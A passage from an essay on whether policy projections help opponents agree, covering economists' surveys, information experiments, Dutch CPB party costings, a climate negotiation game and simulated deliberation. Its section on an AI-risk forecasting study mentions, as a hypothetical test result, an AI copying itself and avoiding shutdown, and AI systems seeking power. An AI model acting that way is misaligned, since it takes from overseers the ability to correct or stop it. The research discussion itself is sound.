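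Pamuk wants governments to use politically settled standards to justify a whole decision system to the public, including how it distributes benefits and burdens. Projections could provide much of the information about these benefits and burdens, but they can't supply the standards.

### When the models disagree

So far everyone has accepted that training lowers C's risk by 5 points. Suppose a second model estimates a reduction of 30 points. Hawks who want to train A can cite the first model and doves who want to train C can cite the second, so their disagreement about values looks like one about statistics. The choice of method alone can cause this. Haushofer and colleagues warned in a 2022 working-paper version of their Kenyan study that a planner with simpler prediction models could have reached different conclusions about whom to pay.

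The disagreement between the models is helpful in one respect. If the rival model is right, C has both the greatest need and the greatest benefit, so hawks and doves should both choose C. They can therefore see that their dispute depends only on how much C would gain from the course, which a trial on people like C could settle. Disagreements between models also do not always affect the choice. If every credible model puts A's gain above 15 points and C's below 10, hawks can choose A without knowing which model is best.

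If nobody has tried a policy, there may be no trial results to show whose estimate is right. Each side then has an estimate that the other rejects, and neither estimate is a public reason. The participants might still accept the full range of estimates as a fair description of what experts know. This would rule out claims that the policy is certain to work or certain to fail, but perhaps not much else.

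### Mapping several routes

Kim and Perdomo's method requires participants to write down their goals before the modelling starts. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think people often find out what they want only when they see what it would take to get it. Writing about environmental assessments, they reject the idea that experts should recommend the best policy. They also reject the idea that politicians should set the goals and leave experts to find the means, because a policy usually has side effects on other things that people value. They illustrate this with a hypothetical climate policy:

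1. A government wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible.
2. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and the cheapest mix includes a lot of fuel from crops.
3. Researchers trace the side effects. Burning less fossil fuel makes the air cleaner, but growing the crops changes how people use land, which may raise food prices and release more greenhouse gases.
4. The public adds food security to its goals.
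5. It then weighs the goals again, and might choose other means or even give up the 2°C target.

An omnipredictor can help a participant who changes the weights on outcomes already in the model. It can help at the fourth step only if someone thought to include food prices.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch would therefore have experts work like the mapmakers in Edenhofer and Minx's comparison. Together with the people affected, the experts would define the problem and explore several policies that reflect rival political views, along with each policy's side effects, uncertainties and value judgements. The public would debate the results and politicians would decide. Afterwards the experts would study what the policy did and use the findings in the next assessment. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already does some of this. Its 2014 report on cutting emissions,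 for example, explored several levels of ambition instead of recommending one. Edenhofer and Kowarsch hope people with opposed values will find that their preferred policies partly overlap, which would be a weak consensus.

Schattschneider's point about power applies to this proposal, since somebody has to choose the routes. Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept this and want policymakers and other interested groups to help choose them. In a later article, according to the German science news service idw, they and their co-authors recommended exploring routes that reflect the interests of different social groups and involving those groups early. Taking part may not always be enough. Modellers wrote the carbon-removal scenarios to answer governments' own questions, yet most of the scenarios still relied on one technology. Experts can also influence the public's goals by choosing which side effects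 to study. If they examine food prices closely and air pollution hardly at all, people may give up a target they would have kept if they had seen both effects.

Reconsidering goals also depends on people judging them by their consequences. Judging goals this way is central to Dewey's philosophy, but someone who believes that rich countries have a duty to stop damaging poor ones may not think the duty ends when food prices rise.

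Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit several practical problems. Mapping takes immense work, for which universities give researchers little credit, and nobody understands the effects of existing climate policies very well. Many governments do not want experts to evaluate their policies, and some politicians and researchers do not want their favoured option challenged. Edenhofer and Kowarsch still think the effort is worthwhile, because they assume that the public and policymakers are not yet well informed about the options and that at least some of those involved are willing to learn.

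## What happens when people who disagree are given projections

Projections can settle an argument only if the people in it disagree about what the policies would do. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman guessed that differences over economic policy among disinterested citizens "derive predominantly from different predictions about the economic consequences of ...". He thought that supporters and opponents of the minimum wage, for example, both wanted workers to earn a decent living but disagreed about whether a legal minimum would achieve that. If he was right, progress in economics could in principle end many such disputes.

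### A survey of economists

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested Friedman's idea on economists. In the summer of 1996 they sent questionnaires to labour economists and public economists (who study taxes and government spending) at 40 leading American research universities. They got replies from 65 labour economists (39%) and 69 public economists (66%).

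In the questionnaires, the economists rated policy proposals from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 100 ("strongly favor"). They estimated quantities that bear on those proposals, such as how many teenagers would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose by 10%. They also answered four questions about their values, covering redistribution, the trade-off between efficiency and equality, and individual versus social responsibility.

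On most proposals, the economists' answers varied about as widely as if they had picked points on the scale at random. Fuchs and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in policy views the estimates and the values explained, separately and together.

| Proposal | Estimates only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 2.5% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| End government job training | 12.3% | 34.6% | 40.9% |
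| End affirmative action | 19.7% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Raise the petrol tax | 0.5% | 21.0% | 23.2% |
| Fund schools from state budgets | 23.7% | 11.0% | 26.6% |
| Require personal retirement accounts | 8.8% | 2.2% | 10.1% |

Values predicted support better than estimates did on most proposals, and by the widest margin on the minimum wage, Friedman's own example. The labour economists disagreed about its effect on jobs, and the middle half of their estimates ran from a 3% fall in teenage employment to no change. But those who expected larger losses were about as likely to support a rise in the minimum wage as those who expected none. On school funding, by contrast, two public economists with the same values whose estimates of the effect on test scores were four points apart typically differed by about 10 points in their support.

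Agreement about effects did not guarantee agreement about policy either. The labour economists nearly all agreed that unions raise wages by 10% to 15%. Fuchs and colleagues attribute this agreement to one researcher, Lewis, who spent years reconciling the conflicting studies. But the same economists were deeply split on whether to make it easier to form unions. Some of that split may come from their disagreement about another factual question, whether unions make workers more productive.

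The labour survey also included a small experiment. In half of the questionnaires, chosen at random, the questions about estimates came before those about policy views. Estimating the effects first made no significant difference to the answers, except that economists who had done so were less willing to raise cash benefits for poor families.

These results are evidence against Friedman, but weaker evidence than the table suggests. Fuchs and colleagues combined four questions into one measure of values, which averages out careless answers, while most of the estimates came from a single question each. The survey also didn't ask about a minimum wage's effects on prices, family incomes and adult workers, which are all part of an economist's view of what it would do. A full set of projections might have explained more than one number did.

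Answers to the values questions may also partly reflect beliefs about facts. When Fuchs and colleagues asked about redistribution that would cost the economy nothing, support was 12 points higher among labour economists and 16 points higher among public economists than when they asked about redistribution in general. So some economists who looked less egalitarian may simply have thought redistribution was expensive. Fuchs and colleagues are not persuaded by this interpretation, partly because the values answers were much more closely related to one another than the policy answers were, but they say it is hard to test.

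The economists also gave a range for each estimate that they were 95% sure contained the true value. For a typical question, 41% of the labour economists' ranges and 34% of the public economists' ranges did not include the average of their colleagues' estimates. If each side in a debate brings its own economist, the two could therefore easily give confident projections that contradict each other.

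### Changing beliefs and changing support

Unlike a survey of this kind, an experiment can show what would happen if someone changed an economist's estimates, because it gives information to some people and not to others. It helps to measure people's beliefs about a policy separately from their support for it, because information may fail to change their beliefs, or may change their beliefs without changing their support.

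Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva published an experiment of this kind in 2015, with about 4,000 Americans. Some saw interactive information about income inequality, the past relationship between top tax rates and economic growth, and the estate tax. They became much more likely to call inequality a serious problem, but their views on income tax rates and help for the poor hardly changed. Support for the estate tax, however, roughly doubled once people learned how few families pay it. The researchers attributed the small effects on other policies partly to distrust of government. Someone may agree that inequality is a problem and still doubt that a government would spend the extra revenue well.

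Most of that information described the present, not the effects of a policy. Stantcheva came closer to testing projections in a 2021 study that showed Americans short videos about income and estate taxes. One video explained who gains and who loses from higher taxes on the rich, another explained how taxes can discourage work and saving, and a third covered both. The first and third videos increased support for progressive taxes. The video about work and saving made little difference on its own.

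An agency could therefore shift opinion by choosing which true effects to publish. This is a good reason to publish several outcomes together. The result from the third video is the most encouraging for that approach, because its viewers also heard about the costs.

Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth found clearer evidence that beliefs about effects matter. In an experiment published in 2020, they told some Americans about research that had found no harm to local workers from a wave of immigration. These people changed their beliefs about jobs and wages and became more supportive of immigration, both in their survey answers and in whether they signed a petition. But the information may also have increased support in other ways, since people became more positive about other effects of immigration too.

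All three experiments asked individuals for their own opinions, but Zezulka and Genin's claim is about what happens between people. A rise in support for a tax is weak evidence of whether its opponents now regard its supporters' reasons as relevant, because an information campaign can change people's minds without helping anyone understand the other side.

### Dutch parties submit their plans

The longest-running attempt to bring projections into a real political debate is in the Netherlands. Since 1986, the government's economic research institute, the CPB, has offered to calculate the effects of parties' plans before national elections. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), the twelfth edition (the title means roughly "choices mapped"), compares each party's plans with a baseline in which policy does not change. It covers the budget, growth, jobs, purchasing power, poverty, housing,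 health care and, with the help of the environmental planning agency PBL, climate and nitrogen pollution.

The table gives some of the results for five of the parties. GroenLinks-PvdA is an alliance of greens and social democrats, D66 is a progressive liberal party, the CDA is Christian democratic, the VVD is conservative-liberal, and JA21 is further to the right.

| Change in yearly spending, 2026 to 2030 (€ billion) | Health | Education | Defence | All spending |
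|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +16.1 | +1.1 | +3.1 | +30.4 |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | +17.9 | +4.1 | +9.4 | +45.3 |
| D66 | +8.7 | +6.2 | +9.4 | +49.4 |
| CDA | +10.5 | +1.4 | +9.4 | +35.2 |
| VVD | +6.4 | −0.4 | +9.4 | +20.6 |
| JA21 | +6.7 | +3.0 | +7.1 | +24.3 |

Voters can learn things from this that a manifesto might not mention. Of the ten parties that took part, only GroenLinks-PvdA would let health spending rise faster than in the baseline. The CPB also describes trade-offs in words. Volt, JA21 and the ChristenUnie would replace most tax credits and allowances with a simpler payment. The CPB expects this to weaken the incentive to work, so that people eventually work fewer hours.

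The CPB warns readers not to treat its results as forecasts, because they leave out most of the practical obstacles to carrying out the plans. It says that completing all of the plans by 2030 would be difficult and in some cases impossible. It considers the comparison between parties more reliable than any single figure, because uncertainty about the economy has only a limited effect on the direction and relative size of a policy's effects. That is plausible when the same uncertainty affects every party, as with a possible recession abroad. But if the model is wrong about a policy that only one party proposes, the error could distort the comparison too.

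### What the parties leave out

Parties decide whether to take part in the costing. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) covered eight parties, and the 2025 edition covered ten of the 27 that stood for election. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, which had won the most seats in 2023, did not take part in 2025, so voters could not use the costing to compare it with its rivals.

The parties also choose which measures they submit to the CPB for costing, and these need not match their manifestos. Laka, which collects documents on nuclear energy, compared the two in *Inventarisatie van standpunten over kernenergie in de programma’s van politieke partijen* (2025). It found that the CDA, D66, Volt and the ChristenUnie supported nuclear power in their manifestos but took billions of euros away from it in the measures they submitted. Voters who read the manifestos could have formed the opposite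 impression of these parties' positions from voters who read the costing.

In the 2023 edition, CPB included only measures worth more than €200 million in its calculations, up from €100 million in 2021 (CPB, 2023). A cheap measure that does a lot of good would be missing from the comparison.

*De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA en benadelen JA21*, an opinion article in Wynia's Week, raises a further objection, which is that the CPB's model assumes the same underlying growth trend for every party. According to the article, this hurts parties that expect lower taxes and less regulation to speed up growth. The article contrasts the CPB with Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, but the comparison is poor because that office is not allowed to assess opposition parties' programmes at all. The CPB also reports each package's long-term effects on hours worked and on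 education, so it doesn't ignore growth altogether. Still, a party whose main argument is that its plans would raise the growth trend has no reason to accept a projection that fixes the trend in advance as a fair account of those plans.

### The 2025 election

Politicians used the figures to attack their opponents. *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau* (Jaspers, 2025), a hostile column about the costing, describes a television appearance by Frans Timmermans, who led GroenLinks-PvdA. Timmermans said angrily that the VVD's programme would push 150,000 people into poverty by 2030, while his own party's would lift 170,000 out of it.

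In one respect, this was what supporters of projections hope for. Timmermans criticised a rival's plan for its effect on poverty, which most VVD voters would presumably accept as relevant, and both figures came from the same official source. But he cited one of dozens of outcomes, and a viewer would not have learned from it what the VVD hoped to gain in exchange.

D66, which had submitted its plans to the CPB, and the Party for Freedom, which had not, went on to win 26 of the 150 seats each. The Party for Freedom lost 11 seats, but it had also brought down the government that summer. The result doesn't show how much of the loss, if any, was due to the missing costing rather than to everything else voters knew about the party.

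The projections may matter more to politicians than to voters. After the election, D66, the VVD and the CDA negotiated a coalition agreement and asked the two planning agencies to analyse it. CPB and PBL's *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026) projected higher employment in the long run, but less secure incomes and possibly a greater reliance on unpaid care. The three parties had submitted quite different packages, yet they were willing to have the same agencies judge their compromise. This suggests they trusted the figures enough to argue from them, though it does not show that the figures helped them agree.

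In the CPB's *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025*, Overvest, Meijerink and Messelin report that parties valued the bureau's expertise and professionalism, and that interviewees sometimes found the long-term indicators too limited to be useful. Such interviews can help improve the next edition. To find out whether the costing improves public debate, researchers would need to compare voters who had seen it with similar voters who had not.

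### Two months of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute studied people who disagreed about the facts far more than the Dutch parties do. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises what happened.

The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all specialists, while nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. For eight weeks in spring 2023, both groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

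| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The groups ended almost as far apart as they began, and the discussion did not cause all of the small movement between them. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

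The institute also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Yet the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

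Otherwise the two groups wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. News that reassured one group might therefore mean little to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that this is partly to be expected, because the two sides would already disagree less if the answer to a single question were likely to bring them together.

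These forecasts date from 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a journal article by the same team, returns to the subject and discusses the limits of adversarial collaboration.

The result weakens the case that careful argument produces agreement about facts, but it is only indirect evidence about projections. The participants made forecasts, so their answers included a guess about how society would respond to the danger. The institute lists that response among the main sources of disagreement. Asking participants for the risk under several stated policies would have separated that guess from their views about AI itself.

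People may also agree on a policy without agreeing on the risk. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying would call for the same response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". That participant could have supported the same safety law as someone in the concerned group, though the project was not designed to measure how often such agreement occurs.

### Negotiating with a climate model in the room

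In the World Climate exercise, participants play delegates at United Nations climate talks. They negotiate emissions cuts and enter their pledges into C-ROADS, a climate simulator that shows how much warming the pledges would lead to. The first offers usually fall well short, and the groups negotiate again. Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommend a similar process, in which people revise their plans after seeing the consequences.

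Juliette Rooney-Varga, John Sterman and colleagues reported in 2018 on more than 2,000 people who took part in 39 sessions in eight countries. After the exercise, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency about it and were more inclined to act. The gains were as large among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets as among other Americans, which suggests the exercise can reach people who might reject a lecture.

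But people's stated intention to act rose with their feeling of urgency, not with how much they had learned. So the simulator may have worked mainly by making the negotiation vivid, and the projections may have mattered less than the experience of failing to meet a target in front of other people.

The researchers compared each person's answers before and after the session and had no control group. Some participants may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted, and a role-play without a simulator might have had as large an effect. A stronger test would have some groups negotiate with the simulator and others with a written briefing, and would follow up months later. Delegates also have to meet a temperature target set in advance, so the sessions provide little evidence about people who disagree over whether the target is worth its cost.

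### Simulating the people as well

Rountree and Gastil, who study public deliberation, proposed in 2026 that language models could simulate the discussion itself. They start from citizens' assemblies and similar "minipublics", in which randomly chosen people spend days studying a policy question. These work fairly well but are expensive and hard to organise on a large scale.

Rountree and Gastil propose that an organiser ask a language model to invent people with different backgrounds and have them discuss a policy. The characters first list the values at stake, then suggest solutions and weigh their advantages and drawbacks, and the model writes a report. Rountree and Gastil tried this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on mental health in schools. The invented parent stressed equal access to care, while the invented teacher worried about privacy and whether parents have a right to know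 that their child has seen a counsellor.

They want such simulations to help human deliberation, not replace it. For example, a trainee facilitator could practise on simulated participants, and officials could get a quick idea of likely objections when there is no time to consult the public. They argue that letting a model decide would mean asking citizens to defer blindly to a computer program.

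The trial run shows that a model can produce a plausible conversation. Rountree and Gastil did not test whether the conversation resembles what real people would say, or whether it improves a later human discussion. They suggest ways to test this, such as checking whether simulated groups change their opinions the way real groups do, but leave the tests to others.

Even a realistic conversation would not supply projections. The invented teacher can say that tracking pupils' mental health might put some of them off seeking help, but that doesn't estimate how many. The method could still help modellers choose which outcomes to project. If privacy comes up in the simulated discussion, they can add it to the list, which may partly answer the complaint that experts choose the outcomes by themselves. Asking actual parents and pupils would be a better way to find out what they care about.

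### The comparison that would settle it

The studies above show that information about effects can change beliefs and sometimes support, and that rival parties will submit their plans to the same model. These results do not establish the further hope that projections help opponents reach a weak consensus, or at least understand what divides them. None of the studies gave some groups forecasts and others projections for the same decision, which is the most important comparison for testing Zezulka and Genin's argument.

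The experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could recruit people who share the hawks' and the doves' views on training places and put them in mixed groups of six. A random half of the groups would see each worker's forecast, and the other half would see each worker's projections with and without training. Every group would then try to agree on who gets the place. Afterwards, each member would say privately whether she endorsed the choice and whether she thought the others' reasons were relevant, so that researchers could distinguish a weak consensus from members giving in.

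If 40% of the groups with forecasts and 60% of those with projections reached a weak consensus, the researchers would need nearly 100 groups of each kind, or about 1,200 people in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a large study, but smaller than many online experiments.

The groups should face at least two decisions. Projections ought to increase agreement in the choice between Workers A and B. When Worker C is added, groups that see the projections might agree less often than groups that don't, because the figures make the conflict of values plain. Lower agreement would not count against projections if the members could accurately say what would be lost under each choice by the other side's standards. The researchers should therefore ask members to estimate these losses and check the answers against the table.
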